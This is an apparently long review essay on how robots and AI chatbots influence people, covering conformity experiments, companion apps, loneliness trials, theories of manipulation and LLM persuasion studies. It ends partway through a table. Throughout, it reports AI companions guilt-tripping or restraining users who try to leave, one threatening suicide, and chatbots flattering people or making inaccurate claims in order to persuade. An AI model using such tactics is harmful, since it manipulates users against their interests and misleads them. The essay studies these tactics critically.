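Adults can resist robots when the task gives them a clear reason to. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people say aloud which of three lines matches a fourth. The others in the room answer first and, on 12 of the 18 trials, all give the same wrong answer. Sixty adults took the test alone, with three human accomplices or with three Nao robots, 20 in each condition. The human accomplices made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. An earlier study with four Naos had also found that adults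 didn't conform.

The children, aged seven to nine, behaved differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth's *Robotics research Tony Belpaeme*, children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots' answers. The children did no worse on trials where the robots answered correctly, so the robots weren't just distracting them.

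The study had no group of children with child accomplices, so it can't show whether a robot influences a child more or less than a classmate does. Vollmer and colleagues also concede that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in, but reply that robots usually belong to someone and can carry that person's authority. They ask whether children would follow a robot's product recommendations more readily than an ordinary advertisement. The doll Cayla, which praised Disney films, raised this question in practice.

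Adults are easier to influence when no answer is obviously right. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) gave 180 students a computer game in which each pump of a balloon earned money but risked bursting it and losing the winnings. Some played alone, some beside a silent Pepper robot, and some beside a Pepper that urged them to keep pumping. The urging led people to take more risks, while the silent robot made no difference. No group heard the same words from a loudspeaker, so it is hard to say how much of the effect was due to the robot.

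The experiment closest to Scheutz's hacker is by Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*. (Social engineering means getting information or access by manipulating people instead of breaking into a system.) A humanoid robot called iCub first asked participants a series of private questions. It then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and when they had won some money, it tried to get them to gamble it. People tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the robot's suggestions and gamble. The robot had earned some trust by being useful, as a con artist might, but participants were gambling prize money, which people risk more readily than their savings.

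A robot may not need anyone's emotional attachment to get through a locked door. Zócalo Public Square's *Why We Should Fear Emotionally Manipulative Robots* describes Harvard students who helped a robot into secured residences "simply because it asked to be let in". The results of the experiment, reported in *Piggybacking Robots* by Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), are less alarming. Only 3 of 16 people who met the robot alone let it in, though 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot had an apparent reason to be there, posing as a delivery machine from an invented company called Robot Grub, 16 of 21 individuals let it in.

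Much of robots' apparent power may be deference to whoever seems to have deployed them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites experiments in which robots led people to pour orange juice over a plant and take a wrong turn during an evacuation. These people presumably complied because they assumed somebody competent had programmed the robot, not because they were fond of it. A dishonest deployer can still use this influence, but it isn't the kind Scheutz described, and an obvious malfunction might end it at once.

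*Knowledge Isn't Power* cites research that links parasocial relationships to purchase intentions and impulse buying. Parasocial relationships are the one-sided attachments people form to fictional characters, celebrities and artificial entities.

It isn't clear how these results apply to robots that run language models. Nao had a hidden operator in Horstmann's study and followed a script in Vollmer's. A robot with a language model could answer each hesitation with a new reason, which ought to make it more persuasive. But talking robots were new to most of these participants, and people who have used chatbots for years may be harder to impress.

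### What a body adds

People give a physical robot more personal space than they give a character on a screen. They also rate it more warmly, comply more readily with its requests and show it more sympathy when it is in distress. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, which collects these findings, suggests that people react instinctively to movement and physical presence, since even infants follow a robot's gaze.

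One of the cited comparisons was between a robot in the room and live video of the same robot. People responded more strongly to the robot in the room, which suggests that its appearance and words don't fully explain their response. Size may explain part of the difference, because a robot usually appears smaller on a monitor than in person.

A body also allows tricks that software can't perform. A robot can hand a customer a product and have no way to take it back, so the customer has to keep it or find somewhere to put it down.

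The strongest recorded attachments are mostly to software rather than robots. Replika users, for example, grieved over a character in a phone app. A body seems to help a machine get a response in the first few minutes, when a chatbot is only text on a screen. Over months, a chatbot that is always available and remembers its user may not need a body to create attachment.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

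*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) comes closest to documenting manipulation by commercial products. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Some users say they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to stop them. In real conversations from three chatbot services and experiments, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones.

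The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers classified the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

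To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one based on the apps' tactics. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

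| Tactic, and Jessie's words | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Seconds spent after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Would stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
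| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

(A few replies in the apps simply ignored the goodbye, and some combined tactics.)

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was the promise of one more thing to say, which worked by making people curious. When the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the promise enjoyed themselves no more than those who received a neutral goodbye. A language model also makes this promise before it has produced anything further to say, and generates the "one more thing" after the user asks what it is.

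Many people stayed to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and found that 43% of these users answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot Jessie pleaded with one participant, they reassured it that it had "been more than enough". Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

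The most effective tactic kept participants chatting less than a minute and a half longer, and the abstract's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement matches the increase in messages, not in time. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. In ordinary use, someone with dinner waiting might leave sooner, and a lonely user at midnight might stay much longer than 98 seconds.

It is also unclear who wrote the manipulation. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises characters made by its users. A possessive boyfriend character who grabs the user's wrist may be following a description that another user wrote. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion. Any of these companies could also detect a goodbye and let the user go, as Flourish does.

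In the repeat experiment, people who had chatted for 15 minutes before saying goodbye were no more susceptible to the trick than those who had chatted for five. Like Nao's plea, it worked without a relationship. Neither experiment included people who had spent months with a companion, so it is still unknown how much attachment adds to the effect.

The evidence on such people is only qualitative. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions claimed to need care, coaxed users to keep talking, pushed the relationship to become more intense and sometimes initiated unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord,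 partly by approaching people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common these tactics are. It does show that they can continue after the fourth message.

Designers can also build the pressure into the rest of an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five companion apps and found game-like features, erotic content and many dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users into acting against their own interests. It reports that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that emotional cues amplify older tricks for holding attention, such as endless recommendations. In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) warned that companies could program similar tricks into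 robots for children and old people.

Some toymakers already seem to be making goodbyes difficult. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* reported that some AI toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. A six-year-old has had less practice than an adult at leaving a needy friend, and the children in Vollmer's study went along with robots that merely gave wrong answers about a line. *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites evidence that children regard robots as friends and tell them secrets they would keep from an adult. Common Sense Media found that some toymakers charge for extra hours, which gives them the same reason as companion app makers to discourage users from leaving.

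### Do companions make people less lonely?

Any criticism of these bonds has to account for their benefits. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. It helped mainly because people felt heard. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one, and a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves.

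The relief seems to be short-lived. Over a week of daily use, it returned with each session but didn't build up. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, which is a low standard for a product sold as a friend. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations.

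*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of longer use, in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than freely chosen ones did. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

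The result that attracted the most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. De Freitas makes the same criticism of the strongest studies suggesting that AI companions replace human company.

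On this evidence, a companion can comfort someone for an evening, but nobody knows what it does over years. The comfort doesn't depend on the tactics that keep people from leaving. De Freitas proposes that designers keep the constant availability and sympathetic replies but remove guilt appeals, feigned distress at parting and language of physical restraint. Companies that depend on engagement may not do this voluntarily. They may be especially reluctant to give up the promise of one more thing, since people who saw that tactic were no more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral goodbye.

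### Can a user consent to this?

A company might answer that its users are adults who know they are talking to a machine and agreed to the terms. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, by computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, tests this defence against the standard of informed consent. A patient gives informed consent to an operation only if she understands what the surgeon will do and is free to refuse. The researchers doubt that users of social robots meet either condition.

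Users often don't understand what the machine can do. A sales robot could read a customer's face with high-speed cameras and search everything she has posted online without showing any sign of either. People also expect someone who influences them to be open to influence in return, and the robot isn't. A company could in principle disclose all of this.

Freedom to refuse is the harder problem. If people respond to social cues without reflection, even an informed user may be unable to resist, just as people grow attached to television characters they know don't exist. The two residents who became most attached to Pepper in the retirement-village study had both recognised its displays as deceptive. Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing "doesn't change how our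 brain works in response". She therefore thinks that laws requiring regular reminders don't address the problem.

This argument goes too far if it means that nobody can consent to an influence that works below reflection. People go to sad films to cry, and they would be annoyed if reflection prevented it. People can also resist the response, as 30 of the 43 who heard Nao beg switched it off anyway. De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a later talk on the farewell experiments, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. Knowing about the particular trick therefore seems to help, even if knowing that the machine is a machine doesn't.

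A better objection is that someone who installs a companion app agrees to its terms before she becomes attached to it, when leaving would be easy. The filmgoer, by contrast, knows roughly what will happen to her and can walk out. Six months after installing the app, the user may find that leaving feels like a bereavement, and the app may plead with her when she tries. We can infer little about whether she would accept this from her original agreement, or from her continued use, which the pleading is designed to produce. Consent to a relationship has to include the ability to end it, so manipulating someone who is trying to leave is harder to excuse than using the same words in the middle of a conversation.

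A woman who knowingly enjoys a chatbot's affection hasn't consented to the company using that affection to sell her a mattress, unless someone told her it might. With a toy, the parent gives consent but the child forms the attachment, often in a room where the parent can't hear what the toy is saying.

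## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A companion that pleads with users not to leave, or a chatbot that covertly promotes products, strikes most people as manipulative. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some conduct counts as manipulation on one account but not on another.

### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the narrow sense philosophers use, means changing someone's mind by openly giving them reasons or incentives they can weigh. A mattress shop's chatbot persuades a customer when it says it works for the shop and truthfully explains why a firmer model would suit his back.

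Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. A security robot coerces a visitor when it blocks the only exit until she hands over her phone. Her judgement is sound when she decides to hand it over.

Deception works through a false belief. For example, a museum's guide robot deceives a visitor when it tells him it was built in Kyoto but it was really built in Ohio, even if none of his decisions depend on where the robot was built.

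Manipulation steers a person's choice by bypassing or misusing their judgement. For example, a travel company's chatbot might mention real layoffs at a customer's firm just before asking her to accept a worse flight, because anxious customers argue less. This is manipulation even though the chatbot has told her nothing false and she is free to refuse.

Some writers would not separate manipulation from deception in this way. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that nearly all deception is manipulation, while others hold that all manipulation is deceptive. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) argues that the two only partly overlap. In one of its examples of manipulation without deception, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers overrate the pills, but the company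 hasn't asserted anything. The museum robot is an example of deception without manipulation, if manipulation has to affect a choice.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". In their example, you love martinis but have good reason not to drink. One group of friends parades the finest martinis in front of you. Another group, who want you sober, quietly share accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain where you are likely to see them. On their view, only the second group manipulates you, even though it leads you to the better decision, because you carry out its plan while thinking it is your own. You knew what the first group was doing and could allow for it.

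One commercial example comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the company could work out when teenagers as young as fourteen felt stressed or useless, and advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied offering advertisers this kind of targeting. If it happened, a girl who saw a make-up advertisement when she felt useless could not have known why it appeared then.

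The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define, since hardly anyone understands the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that the warnings' influence isn't hidden, because smokers know roughly why the pictures are there. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions people normally rely on. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the same pictures would be manipulative. By this test, shoppers on a retailer's website can assume that its assistant is there to sell them something, but people who open an app for sleep advice have no reason to assume that.

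Some manipulation seems to happen openly, which is a problem for the hidden-influence account. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice knows exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels.

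Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist her father's guilt-tripping, they say, he coerced her, and if she could, he persuaded her with bad reasons. Cohen shows how odd the first answer is by applying it to seduction. If open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by proving that somebody had openly seduced him. The second answer isn't much better, because it classes the father's guilt-tripping as persuasion, which Susser and colleagues themselves treat as the model of respectful influence.

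### Faulty mental states

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads someone astray. It describes beliefs, desires and emotions as three "levers" that a manipulator can move, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings.

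This explains why such different tactics seem to belong together. A lie produces a false belief, and a red herring draws attention to an irrelevant one. A temptation produces a desire at odds with the person's own judgement. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing restaurants, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants to eat. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should.

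Noggle can also explain why the same technique is manipulative in some cases and not in others. Describing starving children in vivid detail works on the emotions, but a speaker who does it to make you give the children's suffering its proper weight is moving you towards the ideal. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling.

In Noggle's account, the ideals are the influencer's own, because he models manipulation on lying, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Janice's father, in Barnhill's story, is a problem for this view. He believes that Janice ought to feel guilty, so Noggle has to say that he isn't manipulating her. The philosopher Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle, in which an advertiser uses non-rational methods but believes every word of the advertisement. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulative either, though the conduct may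 be wrong in other ways. His answer is consistent, but it means that no sincere influencer counts as manipulative, including the many salespeople who believe in their product.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises another difficulty, which is that nagging and peer pressure don't obviously put anything faulty into a person's mind. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that pressure is manipulative when people give in against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. But a father who buys his daughter a phone to end three weeks of nagging may have judged correctly that peace was worth the money.

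### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

The theories so far describe one person influencing another. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines software that manipulates people even though nobody designed it to. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use and the difficulty of measuring each, but doesn't settle on a single definition.

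- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to do whatever increases its reward in training. Suppose a video service trains its software to maximise viewing time. A recommendation changes the viewer's mood or tastes, these affect what she watches next, and her watching produces the reward. Because one route from the recommendation to the reward runs through her state of mind, the software has an incentive to alter it. It may still fail to do so, for lack of data or training.
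- **Intent.** A system has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. One possible test is to change how users respond and see whether the system changes its tactics to keep its influence.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The comparison is difficult because people's tastes and opinions change anyway.

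The approach works best for language models trained on human approval. Raters may prefer an answer that sounds authoritative even when it is wrong, and training on their ratings then gives the model an incentive to sound authoritative, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

The list is hard to turn into a definition. If manipulation requires harm, the friends who secretly posted articles about weight gain did not manipulate the drinker, who was better off. If harm isn't required, the definition may include a program that teaches mathematics. The program is rewarded for changing what students believe, it plans its exercises to do so, and the students probably don't know how it chooses them. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a program would be useless if it didn't influence anyone.

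### Four test cases

The table applies the three accounts to four machines. For Carroll and colleagues, it uses a definition that requires all four features, which is stricter than any they commit to.

| Is it manipulation? | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sleep-advice chatbot gives only true facts but hides its goal of selling a mattress | Yes | Only if the deployer chose the facts to mislead or distract | Yes, if the customer ends up worse off |
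| A companion openly makes a user feel guilty for leaving | No | Yes, if the deployer thinks the guilt undeserved | No, because it isn't covert |
| A chatbot openly argues someone out of a conspiracy theory with evidence | No | No | No |
| A system learned to flatter because flattery kept people using it | Not without an intention to hide the influence | Not without an intention to lead astray | Yes, if the flattery is systematic, covert and harmful |

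Computer scientists often treat the use of true facts for a hidden goal as the standard case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. For Noggle, a hidden goal isn't enough, and it also matters what the facts were meant to do. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. A mattress maker does something similar if it has its chatbot talk about sagging springs so that a customer who sleeps badly won't think about her four coffees a day. Noggle would call the same conversation counselling if the maker believed that her mattress was the problem.

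A companion chatbot may openly use guilt to keep a user from leaving, as in the "Please don't leave, I need you!" that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Susser and colleagues considered a similar case, in which Uber's app asked drivers who tried to log off whether they were sure and urged them to keep earning. They judged that this wasn't manipulation, because it was neither hidden nor closely targeted. They could judge a companion more harshly if its plea contained a lie or concealed why the company wanted the user to stay. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who is aware of an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced, which seems wrong for a user who can close the app. Noggle's account best fits the ordinary reaction, because the plea resembles Hansel's sulk, and a designer who thinks that the companion will feel nothing also thinks that the user's guilt is undeserved.

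The accounts agree only because the chatbot is open about what it is doing. Suppose instead that a user asks for help with a recipe, and the deployer has secretly instructed the chatbot to weaken her belief that the moon landings were faked. Susser and colleagues would have to call this manipulation, though they accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified. Noggle wouldn't, even if the chatbot played on her feelings, because the deployer is trying to give her a true belief. But by the same test, a deployer who sincerely believed the landings were faked could use the same methods to spread the conspiracy theory without manipulating anyone. On the strict reading of Carroll and colleagues, somebody has to decide whether losing the belief harms her, which is easy for the moon landings but not for a belief about immigration.

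The hidden version shows the appeal of the hidden-influence account. The user has a complaint against the deployer even if her new belief is true, because she never had the chance to decline the conversation. Janice has a complaint too, although nothing was hidden from her. Secrecy and undeserved pressure are probably two different ways of misusing someone's judgement, and a definition that covers only one will miss clear cases.

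The flattering system raises a separate problem, because there may be nobody who meant to flatter.

### Whose intention?

Suppose the mattress retailer gives Maya's supplier no script, only a target to raise sales by 10%. The software tries different wordings on thousands of customers and keeps the ones that sell. It settles on praising people's taste just before quoting a price. The retailer wanted sales, and the developer wanted a useful product. The software has an intention only in the thin sense that Carroll and colleagues describe.

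The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. Manipulation might never require an intention, or it might always require one, in which case Maya's customers haven't been manipulated. Machines might also manipulate in a looser sense, or do something "manipulation-like". This last option may be accurate, but it leaves unclear whom the customers should complain to.

A more promising account requires less than a full intention to manipulate. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by trying to get him to do what she wants while being reckless about how she does it. She needn't be aware that she is doing this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

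Klenk bases an account of manipulation on this kind of carelessness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The retailer fits this description well because it asked for sales and took no interest in how Maya got them. The account may be too broad, because a supermarket that plays slow music to keep shoppers in the aisles is careless in the same way. But the account does place responsibility on a party that had an aim and could have taken more care.

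In most such cases that party is the deployer. The retailer chose the target, receives the money and can read the conversations. If it learns from them that flattery is producing the sales and decides to keep the flattery, it can no longer say that it only set a target. As with deception, the developer shares the blame if it could have foreseen the result.

### What a regulator could prove

Noggle saw that a rule based on his account would be hard to enforce. Showing that Smith manipulated Jones into anger requires knowing how angry Smith thought Jones already was and should be, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concluded that society should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of punishing it. This is reasonable advice for friends and families, but guilt is not a reliable restraint on companies.

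If a rule required proof that a person intended to manipulate, companies would also benefit from not checking what their chatbots say. A retailer that set a sales target and never read its chatbot's conversations would be safer from liability than a competitor that checked, found flattery and took a month to remove it. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence.

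*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) locates intent in the software. It interprets "purposefully", in the European Union's ban on manipulative techniques, to mean a systematic pattern in a system's behavior rather than an accident. An inspector could look for such a pattern by running many test conversations, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough.

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation, strictly defined, requires an intention and has to succeed, so proving it means examining both the manipulator's mind and the victim's. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could identify such practices from the system prompt, the company's own tests and a sample of conversations. A company that rewarded its software for keeping lonely people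 online, and never checked how it did so, would have difficulty arguing that no reasonable person could have expected manipulation.

Personalisation makes it harder to judge whether a message is manipulative. A court can ask how a reasonable person would take an advertisement that everyone saw, but it is less clear what to ask about a sentence that software composed for one anxious customer. Carroll and colleagues also cite a warning that companies may be unable to monitor or recover all the versions they produce. Requiring companies to keep records would help.

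Susser and colleagues are concerned with hidden practices, so a rule based on their account would not cover the pleading companion. Barnhill has suggested that applied ethicists often need no agreed definition of manipulation and can ask directly what is wrong with a particular kind of influence. A legislature could also proceed without a definition, by forbidding companions to use guilt or threats after a user has said goodbye. An inspector could check compliance quickly without deciding whether the plea was manipulation, but the rule wouldn't cover new tactics that emerged in the software.

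## How strongly conversational AI persuades

Researchers can measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds without first agreeing on what manipulation is. In a typical experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with a language model whose system prompt instructs it to argue for the statement, and then rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about something unrelated. The difference between the two groups' final ratings is the effect of the persuasion, because anything else that shifts people's answers should affect both groups equally.

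A ten-point effect means that the persuaded group's average ends up ten points above the control group's, for example at 55 instead of 45. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides, because everyone may have moved ten points, or a fifth may have moved fifty while the rest stayed where they were. Other studies report the share of people who support a policy, and in those a ten-point effect means ten more supporters per hundred people.

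### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. On average across the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The paper also estimated how much various changes to the model added to this effect.

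| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same further training. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, shifted them by 10.5.

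The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. They had more success with a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a deployer can run a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's help or permission. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

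Of eight persuasion strategies, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about people's experiences and listen sympathetically, were both less effective than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each listener, which many people fear, never added more than one point to its persuasive effect. They tried several methods, using people's explanations of their own views and details such as age and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

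In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some of the opponents, human and machine, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. Human debaters gained nothing from the information.

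News reports often quote another figure from this study, 64.4%. This is the chance that a debate against the informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than a debate against a human, when the two were not equally persuasive. It is not the share of people who changed their minds. In the other conditions, the debates tended to push people away from their opponent's side and towards the side the researchers had assigned them.

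The estimate is also imprecise, since the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time, which left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more than it did in the longer conversations. On balance, personal details of this kind seem to add only a little to persuasion. But none of these three studies tested a chatbot that could draw on months of a user's confessions, as a companion chatbot may be able to.

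### Facts and falsehoods

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of factual claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, using GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions.

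The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Only 62% of its claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

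The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing facts presumably runs short of good ones. A deployer who tells a chatbot to be as convincing as possible and doesn't check what it says can therefore end up misleading people without asking it to lie.

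Listeners cannot be relied on to notice false claims. In later experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners believed the persuader had made things up.

The instruction to use facts doesn't help every model, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of instruction to seven commercial models in experiments with 19,145 people. It helped Claude models slightly, but in both rounds it made OpenAI's model less persuasive. GPT-5 won over 11 more supporters in every hundred people with the instruction and 20 without it. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, but not in those where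 it cited sources and numbers. This is a correlation, and a chatbot may urge action because the listener is already being persuaded. Still, the results suggest that dense factual claims are one effective style and that a newer model may do better with another.

### Machines against human persuaders

People sometimes report a changed opinion just to be agreeable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz that paid for correct answers. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions, choosing between two answers each time. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money by persuading them. The persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

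Claude was better than paid humans at both informing people and misleading them. People working alone answered 70% of questions correctly. When the persuader argued for the right answer, they got 82% right with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a human.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a percentage point with each question, mostly because people grew more resistant to its false arguments. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude went along with it 60% of the time afterwards, compared with 73% otherwise. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument had no such effect. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall, although it misled people more often.

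The humans in that study were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited stronger opponents, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

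| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
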